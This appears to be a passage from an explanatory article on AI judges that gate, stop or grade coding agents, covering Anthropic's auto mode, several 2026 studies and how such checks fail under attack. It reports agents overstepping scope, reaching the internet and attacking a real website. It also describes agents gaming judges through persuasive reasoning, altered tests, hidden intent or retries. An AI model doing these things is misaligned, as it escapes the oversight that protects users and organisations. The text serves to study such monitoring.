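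Anthropic also tried changing what the judge could read. When the judge could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions, possibly because the agent's account of events influenced it. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The restricted view can leave out evidence the judge needs. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the view doesn't show whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. Anthropic has since added selected facts to the view. It now includes the project's standing instructions, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks for any and adds the result.

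### What happens after a denial

When the judge blocks an action, the run continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do next. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included a denial.

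After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user to decide. This limits how long an agent can keep trying to do something the judge classifies as dangerous, and lets a person step in when the judge is wrong. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. Under the current rules, it continues past the limits, though the blocked action still doesn't run.

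### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes. The agent was about to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The judge identified the force-push but accepted the general request as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the judge's instructions, but every version it tried had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

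Anthropic's current rules define consent narrowly. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but a request to force-push this branch does. An approval normally covers one action. The judge should refuse some actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending private data outside the organisation. Users can also set limits, such as "don't push", which the judge has to find in the record each time it rules. These limits can be lost on a long run, because the software condenses older messages to save space and may drop the one that set the limit.

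Consent is hardest to judge when the user hasn't said what the task covers. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that were ambiguous in this way, and auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. Among the actions that reached the judge, it missed 70 percent of those that went beyond the scope and wrongly blocked 32 percent of the acceptable ones. They don't think these results contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because ordinary work contains far fewer such requests.

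In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests to find out why gates fail on them. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own gate, and the gates approved between 54 and 93 percent of out-of-scope actions. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

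Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No judge could have applied those rules, and using a stronger model didn't help. The Codex gate went from missing 77 of 84 actions to missing 82, and the Qwen gate went from missing 25 of 35 to missing 26. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the scope to each request and had the original judges rule on the same actions again.

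| Gate | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply, although the samples are small. The Claude Code figures for misses come from 24 actions, and its gate missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds of judging the original requests. The added sentences were complete and correct because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key. A real user would have to know in advance which limits mattered and write them down.

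Some of the remaining errors reverse the pattern that Anthropic found. In one round with the scope stated, the Codex judge rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised by the user. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence stating the scope, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. Clear instructions may therefore prevent more of these errors than a better gate would, at least for agents that try to follow their instructions.

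### People and the judge on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. In each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran this command, even if the tester approved it.

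The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers as a second check would have stopped only 6 more commands, because both missed the remaining 110.

About 17 percent of testers who saw the planted command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who saw it after 50 or more other requests. The judge's refusal rate didn't change with the length of the session. The testers' lower refusal rate in long sessions fits the idea that people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest from the start.

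Planting commands helps because the researchers know which command is dangerous, every tester faces one, and the judge rules on the same set. The difference of 75 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The study is good evidence that people who routinely approve commands in this situation catch very few dangerous ones.

The study is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and although they knew someone was evaluating them, they didn't know the evaluation was about their approvals. An engineer might be more careful with a command aimed at their own production database. The study also doesn't show how well auto mode handles its hardest cases, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous and most of auto mode's examined misses involved questions of consent. The reported comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it contains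 no false-alarm rate for either side, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the results that August, accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he noted that auto mode had let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

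### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, where the commands were not planted and the agent's actions could harm users. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change to local files, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

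Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions. Manual sessions had a higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm, and the systems flagged all of them. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent despite the equal harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison supports the view that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people practise it, but it can't show that switching modes would cut serious harm by more than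 half.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode compares favourably with approving actions out of habit, but a careful reviewer may do better than either.

### What a gate cannot decide

A gate checks only whether each action is acceptable, so an agent can stay within scope and still fail its task. Yang and colleagues ran repeated tasks with the scope stated, and none of the three agents tried to exceed it. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94 percent of tasks and Codex in 99 percent, but Qwen Code did so in only 49 percent. It often tried to write to its memory files, which its software blocked, and then left the task unfinished.

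Blocking actions can also leave work undone. On the benchmark that includes leaks, Wu and colleagues' trial-run gate reduced the share of tasks ending in harm from 20 to 7 percent. But the share completed safely also fell, from 57 to 49 percent, because the agent declined or paused more often.

In coding, many of the actions that determine quality are never checked before they run. Auto mode lets the agent edit most project files without a check because the edits can be undone, but they can still contain bugs. Adobe uses auto mode for an agent that builds and checks the pricing and promotional pages on its website, and its engineers review the finished changes.

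## Interrupting a run or waiting for its result

Besides gating single actions, a judge can interrupt a run because the agent seems likely to fail. It can stop the run to save the cost of the remaining steps, or redirect the agent. The alternative is to let the agent finish and judge the result. Interrupting helps only if the judge rarely interrupts runs that would have succeeded and the interruption leads to a better outcome than the agent would have reached alone.

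### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a judge checks a sound run T times, raises a false alarm at each check with probability a, and makes its errors independently. The chance of no false alarm is 1 − a at one check and (1 − a)^T over all of them, so

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)^T

In Anthropic's March test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of actions. A judge with that error rate at each of 200 checks would raise at least one false alarm in about 55 percent of sound runs. To reduce that to 5 percent of runs, its error rate would have to be about 0.026 percent, or one false alarm in 3,900 checks. False alarms matter most when they end the run, which a denial in auto mode normally doesn't do.

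However, a judge's errors on one run are rarely independent. With an average false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per check, the share of sound runs that get a false alarm depends on how the errors cluster. If the judge flags a sound run either at every check or at none, only 0.4 percent of sound runs get a false alarm, whatever their length. If no run ever gets more than one, 80 percent of sound runs get a false alarm over 200 checks. A more realistic case lies between these extremes. If the agent works in an unusual style in one run out of ten, and the judge raises all its false alarms in those runs, at 4 percent of checks, the average rate is still 0.4 percent, but only about 10 percent of sound runs get a false alarm over 200 checks.

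So a developer can't tell from the rate per check alone how many runs the judge will disturb. Counting whole runs is safer. If the judge checks 59 successful runs in full without raising an alarm, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it would disturb at most 5 percent of such runs, even if its errors within a run are related.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, built a stopping rule on this idea. It works with any judge that scores an agent's steps:

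1. The developer collects past runs with known results and has the judge score each run after every step.
2. On one half of these runs, a program learns how strongly a sequence of scores points to failure.
3. On the other half, the program finds out how strong that evidence can get in runs that nevertheless succeed, and sets a threshold accordingly.
4. In a new run, the program updates the evidence after every step and stops the agent once it passes the threshold.

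The evidence after step t is a density ratio, which compares how likely the scores so far are in the two kinds of run:

M_t = density of scores 1 to t among failed runs / density of the same scores among successful runs

A ratio of 6 means that such scores are six times as likely in a failed run. Nobody knows the two densities, so the program trains a classifier to estimate g, the chance of success given the scores so far. If π is the share of all past runs that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

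M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

For example, if 60 percent of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 20 percent chance of success, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

To set the threshold, the program records the highest ratio each successful run in the second half reached at any step, sorts these maxima, and picks one near the top. A successful run triggers a false alarm at some step exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so this choice limits how often false alarms occur over a whole run, even though the chance of one accumulates with each step. This holds however the scores at different steps depend on one another.

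The developer chooses α, the largest acceptable share of successful runs to stop, and δ, the acceptable risk that the calibration runs are misleading. The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the rule will stop no more than a share α of the runs that would have succeeded. If α and δ are both 5 percent, the method needs at least 59 successful runs for step 3. With exactly 59, it uses the highest maximum as its threshold, and with fewer, it never stops a run.

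The third step is necessary because the program only estimates the density ratio. With an exact ratio, the program could skip this step, because the ratio's average over successful runs would stay at 1, so at most one successful run in 20 could ever reach 20. With an estimated ratio, a variant of this shortcut exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six datasets that Sadhuka and colleagues tried.

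The guarantee assumes that new successful runs are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so a developer who changes the agent, the judge or the mix of tasks has to calibrate again. The limit is an average over all successful runs. If one successful refund in 20 involves a restocking fee, the rule could stop every one of those and still meet a 5 percent limit. "Successful" means whatever the outcome judge accepted when it labelled the past runs, so a refund with a fault it missed counts as a success. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a rule that never stops a run would satisfy it.

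### What stopping early saves

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions. The judges were weak, with AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. E-valuator stayed within its false-alarm limit on all six datasets. The table shows the results for a false-alarm limit of 40 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

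| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the judge's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Judge's scores, with a threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The rule in the first row can fail even when the judge's probabilities are accurate. In an example from the paper, a judge gives 99 percent of runs a 0.5 percent chance of success and the other 1 percent a 50 percent chance, and is exactly right about both groups. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 succeed in the large group and 500 in the small one. Stopping every run with less than a 1 percent chance of success would stop the entire large group, and so lose about half of all the successes.

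Stopping failed runs early saves tokens, the fragments of text that developers pay for when they use a model. On one dataset, E-valuator kept up to 90 percent of the agent's original accuracy with 80 percent of the tokens. In the detailed results for MATH, a set of competition problems, it used 84 percent of the tokens and accuracy fell from 57 to 49 percent, which is 86 percent of the original. That is a small benefit, because a developer who skipped 16 percent of the problems at random would expect to keep 84 percent of the accuracy for the same tokens. The other stopping rules needed more than 98 percent of the tokens for similar accuracy.

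The trade-off can be better on coding tasks that the agent usually fails. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's scores with simple rules that a program learns from past runs. A rule might fire when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. The evidence starts at 1, grows at each step where a rule fires and shrinks at every other step. In one possible setting, it is multiplied by 2.5 when a rule fires and by 0.83 when none does, so four firings in a row from the start would take it past a threshold of 20.

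Chen and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, as the agent. Their monitor reduced token use by 34 percent but stopped 13.6 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. Among the remaining outputs, the share that were correct rose from 18.3 to 21.6 percent. Keeping 86 percent of the successes with 66 percent of the tokens is clearly better than skipping tasks at random. But the agent succeeded so rarely that the 13.6 percent false-alarm rate may be based on very few successful runs, such as 3 out of 22.

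An agent can also judge whether it will finish a task. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether agents can estimate what a task will take. The software stopped a run as soon as the agent predicted that it couldn't finish. Depending on the model, this saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most, but it also wrongly predicted failure most often.

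### Hard tasks and bad runs

A score can predict failure well without measuring how the current run is going, because some tasks are harder than others. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 runs by coding agents, with many attempts at the same tasks. A predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at a task reached an AUROC of 0.97 across tasks. It gave every attempt at the same task the same score, so it couldn't help decide which attempt to stop.

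They then tested predictors that read the first 20,000 tokens of a run. By that point, the agent had already run tests in 88 percent of the runs in the main collection and edited code in a third. In distinguishing a successful attempt from an unsuccessful one at the same task, the predictors had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. This was true of a model that counted the agent's actions, one that learned only from differences between attempts at the same task, and a small language model that read the text. In the main collection, the action-counting model did slightly better later in the run, with 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but by then only 23 percent of the runs were still going.

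Srinivasan and colleagues also replayed the recorded runs to see what would have happened if a judge had intervened. Each task had a budget of 75,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the policy abandoned every run with a below-median score and started over with the rest of the budget.

| Agent software and model | Success if runs continue | Success if low-scoring runs restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
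| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

In 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and threshold, letting runs continue gave more successes at a lower average cost than restarting them. A fresh attempt at a hard task is about as likely to fail as the one it replaces, and it has less of the budget left. In two of the four settings, restarting low-scoring runs beat restarting the same number of runs at random, by up to 2 points. Nearly all of that gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks.

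These predictors were simple. The language model had only 0.6 billion parameters and learned from final results, so a strong judge that looks for actual mistakes might distinguish failing attempts from successful ones sooner. Restarting from scratch also discards the interrupted run's work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which passes the abandoned run's code edits to the next attempt. With one model, this raised the success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent. Restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8 percent, so almost all of the gain came from reusing the edits.

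### When a correction helps

Instead of ending a run, a judge can tell the agent to reconsider. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when this raises the success rate. They compared runs of the same tasks with and without a judge that intervenes, and measured three rates:

- p, the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention;
- r, the recovery rate, or the share of those failures that become successes with intervention;
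- d, the disruption rate, or the share of the original successes that become failures.

Intervention gains p × r of all tasks and loses (1 − p) × d, so

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when pr > d − pd. Moving pd to the left gives p(r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks with an agent built on Qwen-3-8B, intervention rescued about 12 percent of the runs that would have failed (the recovery rate) and caused about 56 percent of the runs that would have succeeded to fail (the disruption rate). At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent would otherwise fail on more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82 percent, of its tasks. This agent failed on 89 percent, so intervention raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. An agent that failed on only half its tasks would gain 6 points from recoveries and lose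 28 to disruptions.

The judge's accuracy affects the result only through r and d. A more accurate judge disturbs fewer sound runs, but it can't ensure that the agent makes good use of a correction. The judge here, a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks held out from training. Those test runs came from only 21 tasks, so part of the score could reflect which tasks were hard. When the judge's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60 percent, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tested each method with both raw and recalibrated probabilities, making four variants.

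The experiments tested three agents on HotpotQA, GAIA (research and tool-use tasks for general assistants), and the full ALFWorld set of household tasks. The table shows success rates in percent without intervention and with the best of the four variants.

| Agent's model | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
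| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

Even the best variant lowered MiniMax's GAIA score by 30 points. The largest gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, which was statistically significant but near the limit of what the test could detect.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, on tasks where the agent already had the right answer. In one case, the agent knew which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the judge intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent used up its steps without answering. On HotpotQA, MiniMax gave no answer in 3 percent of runs without intervention and in 46 percent with it. It hardly mattered when the judge chose to intervene. Qwen succeeded on 51 percent of the HotpotQA questions when the judge chose the steps, and on 49 percent when the software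 interrupted it at random steps about as often.

The condition is simple arithmetic, so it always gives the right sign for the runs that supplied r and d. There is little evidence for the more useful claim, that a small pilot can predict results on other tasks. The ALFWorld pilot correctly predicted a gain in the full test. But combining the pilot's r and d with the agent's actual failure rate in the full test, 94 percent, gives a predicted gain of 8 points, well above the 2.8 that the best variant achieved. The pilot's disruption rate was based on only about five successes in each pass through the 50 tasks.

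Chance also affects both rates. An agent with a 50 percent chance of solving each task would show recovery and disruption rates of 50 percent if a developer ran it twice with no judge. A pilot should therefore also repeat the runs without intervention to measure how much of the disruption the judge causes.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to strong agents on long tasks. One of the three agents used a small model, and each agent could take at most 15 actions, with at most three interventions. A 200-step run gives an agent more time to recover from a bad correction, but the correction can also disrupt more good work. A 14-billion-parameter judge predicted failure no better than the small one when trained on the same data.

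The warning also gave no detail beyond the possibility that the agent's action would lead to failure. On the support desk, a judge could point out the missing eligibility check, which would show the agent what to do next. Vasudev and colleagues tried longer feedback tailored to the task and the flagged action. It raised Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA from 50 to 54 percent, still below the 57 percent Qwen reached without interruption, and lowered MiniMax's from 37 to 25 percent. But the agent's own model wrote this feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what a better-informed judge could achieve.

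### Choosing among finished runs

A developer who waits can have the agent attempt the task several times and let a judge choose the best result. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how much a perfect judge could gain on HotpotQA by each method.

| Agent's model | No judge | Perfect intervention | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
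| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Choosing between two runs has the higher ceiling for all three agents, partly because it can't derail a run. But it always requires a second run, so the two methods don't have equal budgets. Qwen's ceiling is 68 percent, the share of questions on which at least one of its two attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the ceiling would be 1 − 0.43², or about 82 percent, but an agent that fails a question once will probably fail it again.

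Choosing among attempts therefore helps only when attempts at the same task differ and the judge can tell them apart, which the early predictors couldn't do. A finished run gives the judge more evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of the correct fix each finished attempt had covered, and this measure separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of 0.62. But computing it required the reference solution, which a judge in live use wouldn't have.

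Real judges may fall far short of the ceiling. When Vasudev and colleagues had their judge choose between a successful and a failed run, it picked the successful one on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are too small to show whether the judge did better than chance.

The attempts must also have no outside effects until the judge has chosen. Two attempts at the kettle refund could pay the customer $160. Developers can run coding attempts in separate copies of a project and keep one, but an agent can't phone a supplier four times and keep only the best call.

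### Returning finished work for revision

A grader that sends work back for correction needs only one run at a time, and the agent keeps its draft while it fixes the faults. The outcome grader in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, works this way. In the worked example about electric-car charging, the agent's brief passed on the third grading, after about 13 minutes total. The service starts a fresh grader for each grading, with the same model and tools as the agent. The grader names the criteria that the draft failed, which gives the agent far more specific feedback than the warnings in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment.

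How well this works depends heavily on the rubric. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader with a loosely worded rubric tends to approve everything. If the rubric requires only that the brief "cover" the fees that utilities charge for peak demand, the grader can accept a paragraph on the subject without opening a source. If it requires a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs, the grader has to find the number. Nowicki and Bhat also advise developers to rule out likely shortcuts in advance, such as replacing a dead link with a copy of the page from another site.

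A false alarm usually does little harm here. A grader that wrongly rejects a draft causes another round of work, and a developer who has kept the earlier draft can go back to it if the revision is worse. The risk of a miss accumulates over repeated passes, because the first acceptance ends the process. Suppose a draft contains a fault that the agent never fixes, and the grader overlooks it 10 percent of the time, independently at each pass. The grader would accept the draft within three passes 27 percent of the time, and within twenty passes 88 percent of the time. A fresh grader doesn't carry over the previous grader's mistakes, but it may also overlook a fault that the previous one found.

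If the agent reaches the limit on rounds, the service ends the process without grading the work again, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user then has a draft that never passed, so any software that collects the work should check the recorded result before using it.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents working with the grader succeeded up to 10 points more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. In internal tests of file creation, success improved by 8.4 percent for Word documents and 10.1 percent for PowerPoint presentations. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the announcement doesn't include the number of tasks or the cost of the extra rounds. The gains are still larger than any from intervention in Vasudev and colleagues' tests. This fits the idea that agents make better use of specific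 feedback on a finished draft than of a vague warning halfway through, but the tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison.

### Reviewing runs long afterwards

Waiting causes a different problem when the fault is an action in the outside world. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

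Before publishing the account, Anthropic reviewed about 481 million records of past runs. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. Claude then read those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

In one of the four, which took place in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic didn't discover it until August, too late for any verdict to prevent the intrusion. The first scan was simple enough that a program could probably run a similar check on each network request as the agent sends it, and block requests to addresses outside the test. The second stage, in which a model reads the whole transcript to work out what the agent was doing and why, is much better suited to review after the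 run.

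## Resistance to attack

Most of the error rates given so far come from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the judge. An attacker looks for the cases a judge gets wrong, so a judge that misses few faults in ordinary work may miss many under attack. The attacker may be an outsider, or the agent itself if training has taught it to win approval by any means that works.

### Where manipulation comes from

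*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can persuade judges that a failed task succeeded, even when its actions are unchanged. An in-process judge can avoid this influence by ruling on the proposed action without reading the agent's explanation. An outcome judge can also ignore the reasoning, but it has to read the agent's final reply if that is what it is judging. Its best protection is to check the reply against the end state, such as the payment record for a refund.

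In prompt injection, outsiders plant instructions in a web page, an email or a file, hoping that an agent will follow them. An in-process judge reads the planted text if it can see tool results. Even if it can't, the agent may already be following the instructions when it proposes an action. An outcome judge sees planted text only if the text ends up in the finished work or the judge opens the same sources as the agent. The grader that Nowicki and Bhat describe opens every web page the agent cites, so it reads material that outsiders control. But many injections aim at an action, such as sending out a password, and an outcome judge rules too late to prevent that, even if it isn't deceived.

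An agent with access to files may be able to alter the tests, database or log that a judge relies on. Outcome judges are more exposed to this than in-process judges, because the agent has the whole run to change what the judge will inspect. A gate, which reviews actions before they happen, can refuse such a change, but only if the change reaches the gate. Auto-review, the gate in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, a closed environment where the agent does most of its work. In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, such requests made up 720 of 10,000 actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a model hiding its intent could act inside the sandbox, where auto-review does not review its actions, or make a request that looks harmless.

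### How much extra checks add

How much protection the many checks in a long run provide against an attack depends on how often the judge's misses coincide. Suppose an attack needs three actions that a judge ought to block, and the judge misses 17 percent of such actions, as auto mode's judge did in Anthropic's March test. If the misses are independent, all three actions get through with probability 0.17³, or about 0.5 percent. If a judge that misses one of the actions always misses all three, the probability is 17 percent, the same as with a single check.

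Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Let m be the judge's miss rate on the actions in a particular attack, which is higher for some attacks than for others. If the misses within each attack are otherwise independent, then for an attack that needs n actions,

chance that all n actions pass = average of mⁿ over all attacks

For example, suppose the judge has a blind spot that makes it miss every action in 10 percent of attacks, perhaps because it mistakes a certain kind of request for permission. If its overall miss rate is 17 percent, it misses about 8 percent of the actions in the other attacks. When an attack needs three actions, all three then pass in about 10 percent of attacks, almost entirely because of the blind spot. If the attack needed thirty actions, the figure would still be 10 percent. Repeating the check catches the random misses but not those caused by the blind spot,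 and an attacker who knows about the blind spot can exploit it every time.

Auto mode may have this kind of weakness, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent. A judge that misreads consent once could easily misread it for every related action in the run.

An obvious remedy is to add judges built on different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgement such a panel contains. Nine models from seven companies each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is then

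effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges it had.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94 percent. Better ways of combining the panel's votes closed at most 11 percent of this gap.

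Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, which could make every model err on the same ones, but Kohli estimated that differences in difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap. The panel was also worth about two votes on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two responses. None of the tasks involved agents or attackers, so the two-vote figure may not apply to gates. The results do show that models from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors.

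People and models can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15 percent), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5 percent). The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so human approval added less protection than its overall refusal rate suggests.

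Checks that work in different ways should be less likely to miss the same attacks. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several that Google combines in its browser. A model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, the browser limits which sites the agent can act on, and the agent is supposed to get the user's permission before it completes a payment. The browser enforces the site limit whether or not a model finds an action reasonable, so an argument that fools the model won't remove the limit.

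### What retries do

The calculation for three actions assumed one attempt at each. If the agent can retry after a refusal, and each attempt has an independent 17 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of r attempts passes is 1 − 0.83ʳ.

| Attempts allowed at each action | Attack needs one action | Attack needs three actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 43% | 8% |
| 10 | 84% | 60% |
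| No limit | 100% | 100% |

If an agent can retry without limit, an attack will eventually succeed however many actions it needs, as long as the judge has some chance of missing each one. A lower miss rate only delays this. Agents get the most retries during training, when they may attempt similar tasks thousands of times against the same judge.

If the judge gives the same verdict on every attempt, retrying doesn't help the attacker, and the chance that the judge misses a single harmful action stays at 17 percent. But a refusal usually comes with a reason so that the agent can change its approach. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals in OpenAI's internal use. The reason could also help an agent find a version of a harmful action that the judge will accept.

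Developers therefore limit the number of refusals. Codex stops the run after repeated refusals, and auto mode limits both consecutive refusals and the total in a session. The limit on the total covers refusals scattered among permitted actions. Neither limit reduces the risk to that of a single attempt. As the table shows, three attempts raise the chance of passing one check from 17 to 43 percent, so a limit helps most if reaching it brings in a person or ends the run.

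### Harm spread over several steps

Some attacks contain no single action that a judge ought to block. On the support desk, the agent routinely looks up customers' addresses and writes to delivery companies. But if it sends a delivery company the address of a customer who isn't expecting a delivery, the two steps together leak private information. A judge that considers each action separately could have a miss rate of zero on forbidden actions and still allow this leak, so multiplying miss rates doesn't measure the risk.

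To catch such a leak, the judge must consider the steps together. Auto mode's judge reads the earlier tool calls as well as the new one. According to Anthropic, if the agent writes a program to a file and later runs it, the judge is told to assess what the program does, because the short command that starts it may look harmless.

The record can also mislead a judge when an agent delegates work to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its instructions from the first agent in place of a user's request, so a judge that reads only the subagent's record would treat the task as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions when the first agent delegates the work, while the user's request is still available to the judge. When the subagent finishes, the judge reviews its full action history in case planted text redirected it. If the judge finds a problem, it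 can only attach a warning to the results, because the actions have already taken place.

A judge that considers steps together must also decide when to intervene. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the choice between blocking a risky change when the agent introduces it and waiting until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early stops some changes that would never have caused harm, but waiting leaves only a few chances to block the harmful ones.

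The way developers count successes can hide rejections that come too late. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents, Trębacz and colleagues counted auto-review as successful if it would have rejected at least one action in a run, and it succeeded on 96.1 percent of runs. This measure is fair if the attack needs every step, but it also counts runs in which the harm was complete before the rejected action.

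### Limiting what the judge reads

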